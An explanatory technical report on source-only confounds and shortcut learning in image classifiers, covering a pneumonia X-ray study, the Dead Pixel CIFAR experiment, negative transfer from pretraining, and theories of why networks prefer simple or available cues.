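# Source-only confounds, and when pretraining transfers worse than random initialisation

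## What is a source-only confound, and what does it mean for pretraining to hurt?

A source-only confound is a cue that goes with the correct label in the data a neural network learns a task from, but not in the data it is later used on. A network that relies on such a cue scores well in training and in ordinary tests, then fails in use. Most networks now start from pretrained weights, which come from earlier training on a large general dataset, and this starting point affects which cues they learn to use. Pretraining usually helps, but sometimes it hurts, meaning that a network that starts from random weights ends up making fewer errors. Source-only confounds are one reason this happens.

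Chest X-rays provide a real example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained an image-classifying network on X-rays from two American hospital systems, the NIH Clinical Center and Mount Sinai, and tested it on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. Pneumonia labels were attached to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. The network was scored by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia, so guessing gives 0.5. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the first two systems and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

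Knowing only the hospital is enough to achieve most of that first number. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scores 0.861. The hospital is also easy to identify from the image. A second network, which the team trained to name the hospital, was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from either system. One clue was a metal token, visible in the corner of the image, that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. But the token wasn't necessary, because in a sample of NIH X-rays, about 36 of the 49 regions of the average image were each enough to identify the hospital with 95% certainty.

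The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is weaker evidence than it looks. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on the NIH alone, so it did no worse in Indiana than on either of the original hospitals separately. The 0.931 came largely from telling the two hospitals apart. In a more convincing follow-up experiment, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each system and always with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. With 5% at both, the network scored 0.739 on new X-rays from the same hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the same hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the uncertainty on its scores is wide, but the gain on the original hospitals clearly did not carry over to Indiana.

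### The cue and the rule

Three datasets matter here, and researchers name them inconsistently. *Pretraining data* is the large general dataset on which a network first learns its weights. For the X-ray network this was ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes. *Source data* is the labelled data on which the network then trains for its task, in this case the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. *Target data* is the data on which the network must finally work, with few labels or none, in this case the X-rays from Indiana. Plested and Gedeon (2022) use "source" for the pretraining data in *Deep transfer learning for image classification*. Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Transferability in Deep Learning*, call the pretraining data "upstream" and keep "source" for labelled data from a related domain, which is less confusing.

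*Fine-tuning* means training some or all of the pretrained layers further on the source data. Using *frozen features* means keeping the pretrained layers fixed and training only a new final classifier. *Training from scratch* means starting from random weights.

Now write y for the label and c for a cue. The cue is a source-only confound if

- in the source, P(y | c) ≠ P(y), so that seeing the cue changes the odds of the label;
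- in the target, P(y | c) = P(y), so that seeing it changes nothing.

In the most lopsided Mount Sinai group above, the probability of pneumonia is 5% if the hospital is unknown, 9.9% if the X-ray has features that identify it as Mount Sinai's, and 0.1% if it has features that identify it as the NIH's. In Indiana, an X-ray's chance resemblance to one from Mount Sinai presumably doesn't help predict pneumonia, so the probability stays at Indiana's 1.0%. A *core feature* is a cue that predicts the label in both places, such as a cloudy patch in the lung.

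This definition applies whether or not the cue is a sensible one. In *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation*, Siry, Hémadou and colleagues (2021) built an artificial test, Dead Pixel CIFAR, in which the core feature is a single grey pixel and the confound is the object in the picture. Other definitions depend on what the designer wants. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation "spurious" if it runs through a feature irrelevant to the intended task. Water behind a waterbird is then spurious if the aim is to classify by bird, but the bird is spurious if the aim is to classify by habitat. That is reasonable, but it requires agreement about intentions, whereas checking the two conditions on P(y | c) requires only labelled examples from the source and the target.

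According to the survey, "confounder" also has an older meaning in causal statistics, where it means a common cause of two things. In the X-ray case the common cause is the hospital, which affects both how the images look and how sick the patients are. The token only indicates which hospital took the image. This report always uses "confound" to mean the cue, which in this case is the token.

A *shortcut* is a decision rule, learned by a network, that relies on a confound in the training data and so works in training but fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced "shortcut learning" as the name for a whole family of such failures, bringing together older work on dataset bias, covariate shift and the "Clever Hans effect" (after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face). Its toy example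 is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at top right or bottom left, and the moons at top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes are moved its accuracy falls to chance, because it has learned position instead of shape. Both predicted the label equally well in the training pictures, so the network could not have learned from them that shape was the intended cue.

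Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. Many rules fit the training examples, fewer also work on new examples from the same distribution, and fewer still keep working when the distribution changes. Shortcuts work on new examples from the same distribution but fail when it changes. Testing on held-out source data, the standard precaution in machine learning, cannot expose a shortcut because the held-out data contains the confound too.

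### When pretraining counts as harmful

To say that pretraining hurts is to compare two networks. Take one architecture, run it from pretrained weights and again from random weights on the same source data, and measure both errors on the target. The *negative transfer gap* is

G = (target error with pretraining) − (target error from scratch)

If G is above zero, pretraining has hurt, and the usual name for this is *negative transfer*.

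The idea predates modern deep learning; *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) credits Rosenstein and colleagues with the first experiments. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018) introduced the formula in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* to study whether labelled data from a neighbouring domain helps. In most of their experiments, every network started from ImageNet weights. Jiang and colleagues apply the same subtraction to pretraining itself.

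Wang and colleagues measure negative transfer by taking an algorithm's error with transfer and subtracting the same algorithm's error without it. If they instead subtracted the lowest error that any method can reach without transfer, every weak method would show "negative transfer", including one that ignores the transferred material. If they used the best possible method on both sides, the gap could never be positive, because the best transfer method can discard what it receives.

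This choice can reverse a conclusion. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, 2026) compared seven pretrained models with randomly initialised copies of the same architectures, training only a classifier on top. The pretrained versions scored 2.58 percentage points higher on average. But the best of them averaged 73.1% accuracy, while ROCKET, an established method that uses random filters and no pretraining, averaged 75.4%. Only the first comparison isolates the effect of the pretrained weights, and even that one does not measure G, because the random networks stayed frozen. *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that simple, well-tuned supervised models match or beat large pretrained ones in genomics, satellite imaging and time series. That is a good reason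 to try the simple model first, but much weaker evidence of what pretrained weights do to a given network.

*EMG-FM-Bench* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned nine pretrained models on electrical recordings of muscle activity and also trained each architecture from scratch. Averaged over 19 datasets, MOMENT-Base had an accuracy of 46.8% after fine-tuning and 57.3% from scratch. The errors are 53.2% and 42.7%, so G is +10.5 points. For Chronos-2-Base the accuracies were 56.5% and 40.4%, so G is −16.1 points. Average G was positive for three of the nine models. No confound had been deliberately added to these recordings, and a positive G shows that pretraining hurt but doesn't identify the cause.

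G also depends on the number of labelled target examples, mostly because the baseline improves with more labels. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues transferred from Amazon product photos to digital camera photos in 31 categories. Their gap was −73.7 points with no target labels, −28.4 with labels on 10% of the target training images, −1.5 with 30%, and +4.6 with 50%. The transfer method kept improving as the labels increased, from 76.2% to 84.5% accuracy, but the network without transfer improved much more, from 2.5% (about chance) to 89.1%.

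When the source is confounded, the network trained from scratch still has all the labelled source data, so even without target labels it may do better than guessing and G can be positive. Adding target labels should give the from-scratch network more to learn from, which tends to raise G. It should also give both networks examples in which the confound no longer predicts the label, which would shrink any part of G that the confound was causing. Which effect is larger has to be measured, so a value of G is hard to interpret without the number of target labels. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings, measures the benefit of pretraining at six amounts of labelled data.

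Training from scratch also needs different settings from fine-tuning, and using the same settings for both usually makes pretraining look better than it is. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, trained object detectors from random weights with settings chosen for pretrained ones, changing only the length of training. Pretraining seemed to help when training stopped early, but with longer training the from-scratch detectors were no worse, even with a tenth of the data. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) reports that training from scratch generally did best with higher learning rates and stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and that it always gained from longer training, while fine-tuning did not.

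The fine-tuned network can also be the badly tuned one. MOMENT-Base scored 52.2% with frozen features but 46.8% after fine-tuning, which suggests that part of its +10.5-point gap to the from-scratch network comes from how it was fine-tuned. The frozen version still trails the from-scratch network by 5.1 points.

A difference between pretraining and random initialisation can also be due to chance. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that pretraining helped on average in 23 of 30 pairings of model and dataset, but only 5 of the gains were more than twice the variation between random seeds. One loss was also that large. On the APAVA dataset, the LUNA model scored 0.290 lower with pretraining than without. When both versions used the same learning rate, the pretrained one still scored between 0.124 and 0.287 lower at each of three rates. Claims of negative transfer should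 meet roughly this standard of evidence, but few do.

### Two places for the confound

"The pretrained model relied on a spurious cue" can describe two different experiments. In one, a network with ordinary pretraining learns the task from confounded source data and is then tested on target data where the confound no longer holds. In the other, the confound is in the pretraining data and the network is then fine-tuned on clean data. Any reliance on the cue must then have survived fine-tuning, which is known as *bias transfer*. The two are easy to mix up because "source" can mean either the task's training data or the pretraining data.

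| Arrangement | Pretraining data | Source data | Target data | Can a network trained from scratch learn the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded source | General; no labels for this task | Task labels, with the confound | Few labels or none; the cue is uninformative | Yes |
| Confounded pretraining | Contains the confound, with or without labels | Task labels, without the confound | Few labels or none; the cue is uninformative | No |

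Only the confounded source involves a source-only confound in the strict sense. This distinction matters because a network trained from scratch is never exposed to a confound that is only in the pretraining data, so if only the pretrained network relies on it, that reliance must come from pretraining. Plested and Gedeon give the likely mechanism: fine-tuning does not move weights far from their pretrained values, especially when the new dataset is small, so it does not fully undo a response to unsuitable features.

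When the confound is in the source data, both networks can learn the shortcut, and G can have either sign. In Dead Pixel CIFAR, pretraining made things worse. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports the opposite for photographs of dogs and cats with an added shortcut cue. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on the shortcut when it started from random weights, but relied more on the animals when it was pretrained on ImageNet. This is unsurprising, since ImageNet contains many dogs and cats. The X-ray study also has a confounded source, but G can't be calculated from it because all its pneumonia networks started from ImageNet weights rather than random ones.

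Real systems do not always fit one row of the table. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten publicly available models for microscope images of tissue and found that all of them strongly encode which medical centre an image came from, through differences such as staining. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy from all but one of the ten. Pretraining has made information about the centre easy to use, but it becomes a confound only if some centres have more of one cancer type than other centres do in the labelled data used afterwards. Classifiers built on these models did tend to confuse a tissue image with images of other classes from the same centre. Finding out whether networks trained from scratch on the same slides would make more or fewer such errors requires a separate measurement.

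## What does the dead-pixel experiment show?

In Dead Pixel CIFAR, a network can learn to label its training data correctly in two ways, only one of which works on the target data. Siry and colleagues designed it as a case where starting from pretrained weights, the usual choice, should hurt performance on the target. It is part of their argument about unsupervised domain adaptation, which means training on labelled source data and unlabelled target data to do well on the target. Most methods try to make the two domains look alike to the network. Siry and colleagues argue that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for a low target error, and that much of the methods' success comes from less visible choices, such as the pretrained weights and the design of the network.

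### How the test works

The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, ships and trucks. Each Dead Pixel image is one of these photographs with a single pixel turned grey, chosen from ten in the upper left. In both domains, the label is the index of the grey pixel, from 0 to 9, and never depends directly on what the picture shows.

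The domains differ only in how the pixel is picked. In the source, its index matches the object's class number. CIFAR-10 numbers frogs 6 and ships 8, so pixel 6 is greyed in every frog image and pixel 8 in every ship image. In the target, the choice of pixel does not depend on the object, so any of the ten pixels can be greyed in a frog image.

| Image | Where it occurs | Correct label | Answer from the pixel | Answer from the object |
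|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog, pixel 6 grey | Source and target | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ship, pixel 8 grey | Source and target | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Frog, pixel 8 grey | Target only | 8 | 8 | 6 |

The pixel is therefore the core feature and the object is the source-only confound. In the source, the probability of label 6 is 10% overall and 100% for images of frogs, while in the target it is 10% for both. The two roles are easy to confuse because the object normally determines the label in CIFAR-10, and a grey pixel looks like a stray mark, as the metal token was in the X-rays.

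A network that used only the pixel would score 100% in both domains. A network that used only the object could also score 100% in the source, but it would score about 10% in the target, however well it recognised objects, because the object there carries no information about which pixel is grey.

This makes target accuracy unusually easy to interpret. Suppose a network goes by the pixel on a fraction p of the target images, and by the object on the rest. Then

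target accuracy = p + (1 − p)/10

An accuracy of 55%, for example, would mean that the network relied on the pixel half the time. Real networks may combine the cues in more complicated ways, but the formula gives a rough idea of how much a network relies on each. The X-ray study could not measure this as directly, because the Indiana patients differed from the others in many ways besides the hospital.

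Collecting more source data would not solve the problem, because the source contains only ten of the hundred possible pairings of object and pixel. The target contains all hundred, so about 90% of its images have pairings that the source could never have produced. This is called an *out-of-support shift*. (In an *in-support* shift, the target contains only inputs that the source could have produced, though perhaps in different proportions.) The network has no labelled examples from which to learn how to classify a frog that has a ship's pixel.

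If anything, the grey pixel predicts the source labels slightly better than the object does. The pixel is always right, but networks make some mistakes when they recognise objects, even after training on all of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports 95.4% accuracy on the ordinary object task with standard pretraining and 94.1% from scratch. A pretrained network that relies on the object is therefore using the slightly less reliable cue, even for predicting the source labels.

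### The prediction and the result

Siry and colleagues expected pretraining to make the network rely more on the object, because a network pretrained to classify photographs already has features that respond to objects. A network with random weights starts without those features, and a grey pixel in a fixed place is an easy pattern to learn.

The head start is large. The same 2020 paper trained networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 task with different numbers of images:

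| Training images | Accuracy with pretraining | Accuracy from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48.5% | 12.3% |
| 800 | 74.2% | 20.9% |
| 6,400 | 87.3% | 71.4% |
| 12,800 | 92.0% | 81.2% |
| 50,000 | 95.4% | 94.1% |

The from-scratch network needed more than 6,400 images to do as well as the pretrained one did with 800. With all 50,000 images, the two were almost equal. Pretraining makes the object much more *available*, meaning easier to learn to use, but hardly changes how well the network recognises objects after training on the full dataset. This could matter a great deal in Dead Pixel CIFAR, because once a network has fitted the source labels using the object, little training signal remains for learning the pixel.

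Siry and colleagues announced that pretraining would "fail completely" on this test. Taken literally, that means a target accuracy of about 10%.

The from-scratch network did about as well as expected. Trained only on the labelled source images, it scored 95% on the target. By the formula above, it relied on the pixel about 94% of the time. With DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), it scored 99%. DANN adds a second classifier that tries to tell from the network's features whether an image is from the source or the target, and trains the network to make this impossible.

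A plausible explanation for the gain from DANN is that features recording both the object and the pixel reveal the domain, since a frog with a ship's pixel can only come from the target. Dropping either cue prevents this. DANN has no mechanism for choosing the right one to drop, but a network that already relies mostly on the pixel will probably drop the object.

The pretrained network did worse than the from-scratch one, so the negative transfer gap G was positive, as predicted, but it still used the pixel. Its exact accuracy could not be found. It must lie between the 10% that a network ignoring the pixel would get and the from-scratch results, so the size of G is very uncertain.

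So the experiment supports a weaker claim than its designers made. Pretraining made the network rely more on the confound, but the network could still detect the pixel.

A case with the roles reversed also suggests that pretraining on objects leaves a network able to use artificial cues. *CUDA* (2023) spoils a photo collection for anyone who trains on it by blurring each class of images with its own filter, so the object is the label and the filter is the confound. A pretrained ResNet-18 scored 94.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images after fine-tuning on clean ones, but only 42.4% after fine-tuning on filtered ones. With frozen features, it scored 48.2%. Some of this loss may come from the blur itself, because the network was trained on blurred images and tested on sharp ones. Still, pretraining on objects does not seem to have been enough to make the network rely on them when a filter predicted the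 label just as well.

### How much weight the result can bear

The biggest weakness of the dead-pixel comparison is that a positive G has two possible explanations. Pretraining may make the object easier to use, which is the explanation Siry and colleagues had in mind. It may also make a single grey pixel harder to use, because detecting one pixel in a corner does little to help a network classify photographs, and ignoring it should help. If this second effect fully explained the positive G, the pretrained network would do worse even without a confound.

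One could separate the two explanations by picking the grey pixel at random in the source as well, so that the object predicts nothing in either domain, and training both networks again. If the pretrained network then matched the from-scratch one, the confound would have caused the original gap. If it still lagged by as much, the cause would be the pretrained network's difficulty with the pixel.

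The experiment also used only one architecture, and a network's design affects how easily it can pick out a single pixel. The correlation between object and pixel in the source was perfect, while real confounds, like those in the X-rays, rarely are. If object and pixel had mismatched in even 5% of the source images, the object rule would have made errors in training, and both networks would have had a training signal to correct it.

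Siry and colleagues give no spread for the dead-pixel result, so we can't tell how much it would vary between training runs. If they tested on 10,000 images, the usual number for CIFAR-10, random choice of test images would move a score of 95% by only about 0.2 points. Variation between runs can be much larger, especially when two rules fit the training data equally well and small differences early in training may decide which one the model learns.

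For these reasons, the experiment is best read as an existence proof. It shows that a network can do worse with pretraining than without it on a task where the source contains a confound of the kind that pretraining favours. It does not measure how often real tasks have such a confound.

### Pretraining on ordinary tasks

In the same paper, Siry and colleagues compared pretraining with training from scratch on eight ordinary transfers, where pretraining mostly helped. This is compatible with the dead-pixel result because the label in ordinary image tasks names the object, so pretraining's bias towards objects favours the core feature. Dead Pixel CIFAR keeps the photographs but changes what the label means, which makes the same bias harmful.

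Pretraining might help on the ordinary tasks in two ways. The pretrained features may already place target images close to source images of the same class, leaving little to learn. Or the pretrained weights may be a good starting point because fine-tuning from them tends to reach a rule that also works on the target.

A nearest-neighbour test can help to tell these apart. It gives each image the label of the labelled image with the most similar network features. The test involves no further training, so it measures how well the features work by themselves. The results suggest that pretraining helps partly by providing good ready-made features and partly by steering fine-tuning.

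Steering would help explain how pretraining can do harm in Dead Pixel CIFAR. Both the pixel rule and the object rule can fit the source labels, so the source error does not determine which rule the model learns. The outcome can then depend on the starting weights, even if fine-tuning can change every layer.

Another of the paper's experiments tests the effect of pretraining only on the classifier head, the part that turns features into a class. Siry and colleagues froze the network's features and started one head from random weights and another from weights learned on 200 other classes, with images from both domains. After training on source labels alone, the pretrained head did worse on four of the five transfers. From photographs to paintings, for example, it scored 64.1% and the random head scored 70.8%, so G is +6.7 points.

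This is surprising because the pretrained head had already been trained on images from the target domain. But the evidence is weak. The spreads of the two heads' scores overlap, and if the heads were equally good, the pretrained one would still lose at least four of five comparisons about 19% of the time. Both heads also used the same features, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of pretraining the features. Nobody had planted a confound in these images, so even a reliable difference might come from something other than a confound, such as the head adapting too closely to its first 200 classes.

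## Why does a network trained from scratch prefer one cue to another?

Which cue a network prefers depends on predictivity and availability. *Predictivity* is how well a cue alone predicts the label in the training data. *Availability* is how easily a given network, from given starting weights, learns to use a cue, so it depends on the network as well as the data. In Dead Pixel CIFAR, the network trained from scratch relied mostly on the grey pixel, although the pixel and the object had almost the same predictivity.

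### Separating predictivity from availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial data in which they could set the two independently. Each example began as two numbers, one for the core feature and one for a shortcut cue. Both tended to be positive in one class and negative in the other, and a cue's predictivity was the share of examples in which its sign matched the class. The core feature's predictivity was always 90%, while the shortcut's varied between 50% and 90%.

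To control availability, the team multiplied each cue's number by a chosen factor and spread the result over 100 inputs, along a random direction specific to that cue. The network received the sum of the two resulting vectors. Multiplying a number by 64 keeps its sign, so it adds no information about the class, but it makes that cue account for far more of the variation in the input.

After training, the team tested each network on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two numbers. A network's reliance on the shortcut is how closely its answers follow the shortcut cue minus how closely they follow the core feature, on a scale from −1 (core only) to +1 (shortcut only). Then

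shortcut bias = (reliance of the network) − (reliance of the best possible classifier)

The subtraction is needed because a weaker cue can still carry some extra information, in which case even the best classifier would use it a little.

When both cues were 90% predictive, an eight-layer network preferred the one with the larger factor. When that factor was large enough, the network preferred the cue with the larger factor even if it was less predictive. Deeper networks were more biased, and networks with only linear units showed little bias.

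In images, a cue's size works like the multiplying factor. Hermann and colleagues trained a randomly initialised ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours were the two cues. The network relied more on the circle's colour as they enlarged the circle, up to five times its original area. At four times the original area, the network favoured the circle's colour even when it was the less predictive cue.

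The team found something similar with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the background became more predictive in training, the networks' accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background fell much further than a statistically optimal classifier's would have. The networks relied more on the bird when the team enlarged it, cut away parts of the background or removed the background's colour.

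But size can't be the whole explanation, since the from-scratch network in Dead Pixel CIFAR preferred one pixel out of 1,024 to an object that often fills much of the picture.

### Simple cues

The pixel has the advantage of being simple. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that cue alone. A number that is positive in one class and negative in the other needs one piece, while a number for which the classes alternate across five bands needs four. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to produce networks that use the simplest cue.

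One of Shah and colleagues' tests stacks a handwritten MNIST digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs the digit 0 with a car, and the other pairs 1 with a truck. After training, they randomised either the digit or the photograph in the test images, so that it no longer predicted the label. They scored the networks by a variant of AUC on which guessing gives 0.5 and perfect classification gives 1.

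The score stayed at 1.00 when the photographs were randomised but fell to between 0.50 and 0.54 when the digits were, across four standard architectures and three choices of digits and objects. The networks ignored the photographs almost completely, even though they could learn from them. One of the architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

That 95.4% leaves open another explanation. Digits are easier to classify without error, so the networks may have relied on them because they were the more predictive cue. Shah and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which the simple cue was right only 95% of the time, while each of the complex cues, with seven alternating bands, was always right. Adding the simple cue to the training data lowered accuracy on new data from the same distribution from 100% to about 95%, and accuracy fell to chance when that cue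 was randomised. A search over learning rates and other training settings did not solve the problem.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) describes a ten-class version of the digit test. In training, each digit from 0 to 9 is paired with one class of photograph, and in testing the pairings are random. The label follows the photograph, but about 99% of the network's test predictions matched the digit. The layout is the same as in Dead Pixel CIFAR, except that the simple cue is now the confound, so the preference for it that helps in Dead Pixel CIFAR ruins test accuracy here.

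"Simple" is harder to define for ordinary photographs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier work lacked a general definition of a feature, and so used partly artificial images in which the cues are easy to define. The paper's own definition covers only networks with one hidden layer. Counting straight pieces works when a cue is a single number, but nobody counted them for trucks and cars, so it is an assumption, though a very plausible one, that the digit is simpler.

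### A cue the size of one pixel

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) aimed to let people publish images that others could not usefully train on. It changed one pixel in each CIFAR-10 training image, using the same position and colour throughout a class, and left the test images unchanged. The label still refers to the object, so the object is the core feature and the pixel is the confound, the reverse of Dead Pixel CIFAR.

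A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images scored 15.6% on clean ones, compared with 94.0% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. Other architectures did about as badly, including small vision transformers, which scored about 18%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, ResNet-18 fell from 76.2% to 9.7%.

Clean images lack the pixel, so these scores do not measure what the network does when the pixel and the object disagree. Wu and colleagues also tested this by moving the pixel changes onto other training images, and the network's answer matched the pixel 72% of the time. The true preference for the pixel may be stronger, because they transferred the change in colour instead of the colour itself, so the pixel could end up a different shade.

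Not every pixel works this well. For each class, the team had searched for the position and colour that differed most, and most consistently, from the original images. They also tried less carefully chosen pixels:

| Pixel added to the training images of each class | ResNet-18 accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| None | 94.0% |
| Position and colour found by the search | 15.6% |
| Position found by the search, colour random in each image | 46.2% |
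| Position and colour chosen at random, then fixed for the class | 50.7% (± 11.3) |
| Colour fixed for the class, position different in each image | 85.3% |

A fixed position matters more than a fixed colour. That fits Dead Pixel CIFAR, where only the position varies. With a randomly chosen pixel, the network still classified about half of the clean images correctly, so it must also have learned a good deal about the objects. So an easy cue does not always stop a network from learning a harder one.

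Wu and colleagues also found that, when the network first reached 90% training accuracy, its weights had moved much less on the one-pixel images than on clean ones. They interpret this as a sign that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, tends to find a solution close to where it starts. If that is right, the starting weights should affect which cue the network learns. But starting close to a good solution does not always prevent the network from learning the pixel cue. A ResNet-18 that had already learned clean CIFAR-10 still came to rely on the pixel when the team fine-tuned it on the altered images.

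### What makes a cue quick to learn

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, by Lim, Kim and Moon, turns availability into a formula that applies to any labelling of the training data. The formula uses the *neural tangent kernel*. This is a table that records, for every pair of training examples, how strongly a small training step on one example changes the network's output on the other. For examples x and x′, the entry is

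K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output on x changes when each weight changes.

An eigenvector of this table is a pattern of outputs across the training set that training can correct without disturbing the other patterns. Its eigenvalue λ determines how fast this happens. Suppose the network is so wide that the table hardly changes during training, and that training minimises the squared error. Then the error along eigenvector i at time t is

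error_i(t) = error_i(0) · exp(−ηλ_i t)

where η is the learning rate. If one pattern has an eigenvalue of 10 and another has an eigenvalue of 1, the second still has 74% of its error left when the first is down to 5%.

A cue should therefore be quick to learn if the labels it suggests resemble patterns with large eigenvalues. Write g for those labels, as a list of +1s and −1s, and v_i for the eigenvectors. The availability of the cue is

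A(K, g) = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖_F) = Σ_i [λ_i / √(Σ_j λ_j²)] · ⟨v_i, g/‖g‖⟩²

This is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how closely g matches each pattern and divided by the overall size of the table, ‖K‖_F.

Lim, Kim and Moon tried the formula on Patched-MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. In training, a small patch appears in the corner of 95% of the images in the first class and 5% of those in the second. In testing, it appears in half the images in each class. The digit's shape is the core feature, and the patch is a source-only confound with a predictivity of 95%. In a small two-layer network, the patch had a higher availability than the true labels. Its availability rose when the team enlarged it from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels, as the experiment with circles and squares would suggest.

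The network's predictions on test images followed the patch more closely than the digit early in training, but not later, when it had also learned the digits fairly well. Availability predicted which cue the network learned first, but not which cue affected its predictions more in the end.

The team also showed that, for linear networks whose training examples form clusters, a direction gets a larger eigenvalue when more examples lie along it and when they lie further from the origin. Examples that fit a strong confound make up most of the training data, so their clusters are large, and the network learns the corresponding directions first.

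Hermann and colleagues used the same kind of kernel to work out when availability should outweigh predictivity. In their approximation, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, leans towards a more available shortcut cue if

a_s μ_s > a_c μ_c

Here a is a cue's multiplying factor, μ is the distance of its class averages from zero before multiplication, and s and c stand for shortcut and core. Predictivities of 85% and 90% correspond to μ = 1.04 and μ = 1.28, so the shortcut cue would need a factor only 1.24 times as large as the core cue's. A linear network would prefer neither cue.

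This condition gives the direction of the bias but little information about its strength. The derivation assumes that examples of the same class vary little. The difference between the cues also appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure of sensitivity to them, so the effect could be tiny near the threshold.

The availability formula can also fail to identify the cue a network ends up following. Lim, Kim and Moon trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds. The network ended up following the background, even though the formula consistently gave the background a lower availability than the true labels. This seems to be because the network began by classifying every bird as a landbird, which was right for 78% of the training images. Those predictions match the true labels better than the background, so the formula gave the true labels a high score.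 The background predicted 95% of the labels, which probably explains why it mattered more later.

### The dispute over margins

Speed alone doesn't explain why a network that starts with a confound fails to switch to a better cue later. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute this to a preference for large *margins*. With labels of +1 and −1, an example's margin is its label times the model's output, so it is positive when the answer is right and larger when the model is more confident in that answer.

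Even on a very easy task, a model can rely on a shortcut when a perfect cue is available. In one example, a linear model receives 300 numbers. One, the core feature, is the label itself, so a model that used only this number would never make a mistake. Another is a shortcut cue, equal to +10 or −10, whose sign matches the label in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The other 298 are random noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model scored 100% on the training data but less than 40% on the test data. Using either cue requires only one straight boundary, so a preference for boundaries with fewer straight pieces cannot explain this result.

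Puli and colleagues propose an explanation based on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. This loss keeps falling as margins grow, even when every answer is already right. A linear model trained on it drifts towards the *max-margin* solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Because the shortcut cue is ten times as large as the core feature, a weight of 0.1 on it has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the core feature. The shortcut gets 10% of the training examples wrong, but the model can memorise those using the noise inputs. The team proved that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the shortcut cue is large enough, the noise inputs are numerous enough and the exceptions are few enough.

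Their remedy is *margin control*, which uses losses that penalise margins above a threshold, pushing all margins towards the same value. A shortcut cue produces larger margins on the examples that fit it than on the exceptions, whereas a perfect core feature can give every example the same margin. In their linear task, with fewer inputs than examples, they proved that a model with exactly equal margins uses only the core feature. On Waterbirds, all four losses raised accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background, from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, though these are averages of only two runs.

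Lim, Kim and Moon accept that margins matter but argue that they are not the only cause. One form of margin control adds a penalty on the square of the model's output. For a linear model, they prove that as this penalty becomes very strong, the decision boundary approaches the one produced by training on squared error, which can itself favour the confound.

Their formula shows how. Suppose that one cluster contains 90% of the examples and another contains 10%, with their centres at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin. If s is the variance of the examples around their centres, the weight on each cluster's direction has size

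w = π / (s + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the examples. With no variance, both weights are 1. With s = 0.1, they are 0.90 and 0.50, so the larger cluster has more influence even after training has finished. If most examples fit the confound, the confound benefits.

Their evidence from real images is weaker. They report that shortcut learning persisted on Waterbirds with margin control, on the grounds that the network's predictions matched a "shortcut label" on about 83% of test images and the true label on about 82%. But they chose the shortcut label by looking at what the network predicted for most images in each group, so it was almost bound to match slightly more often.

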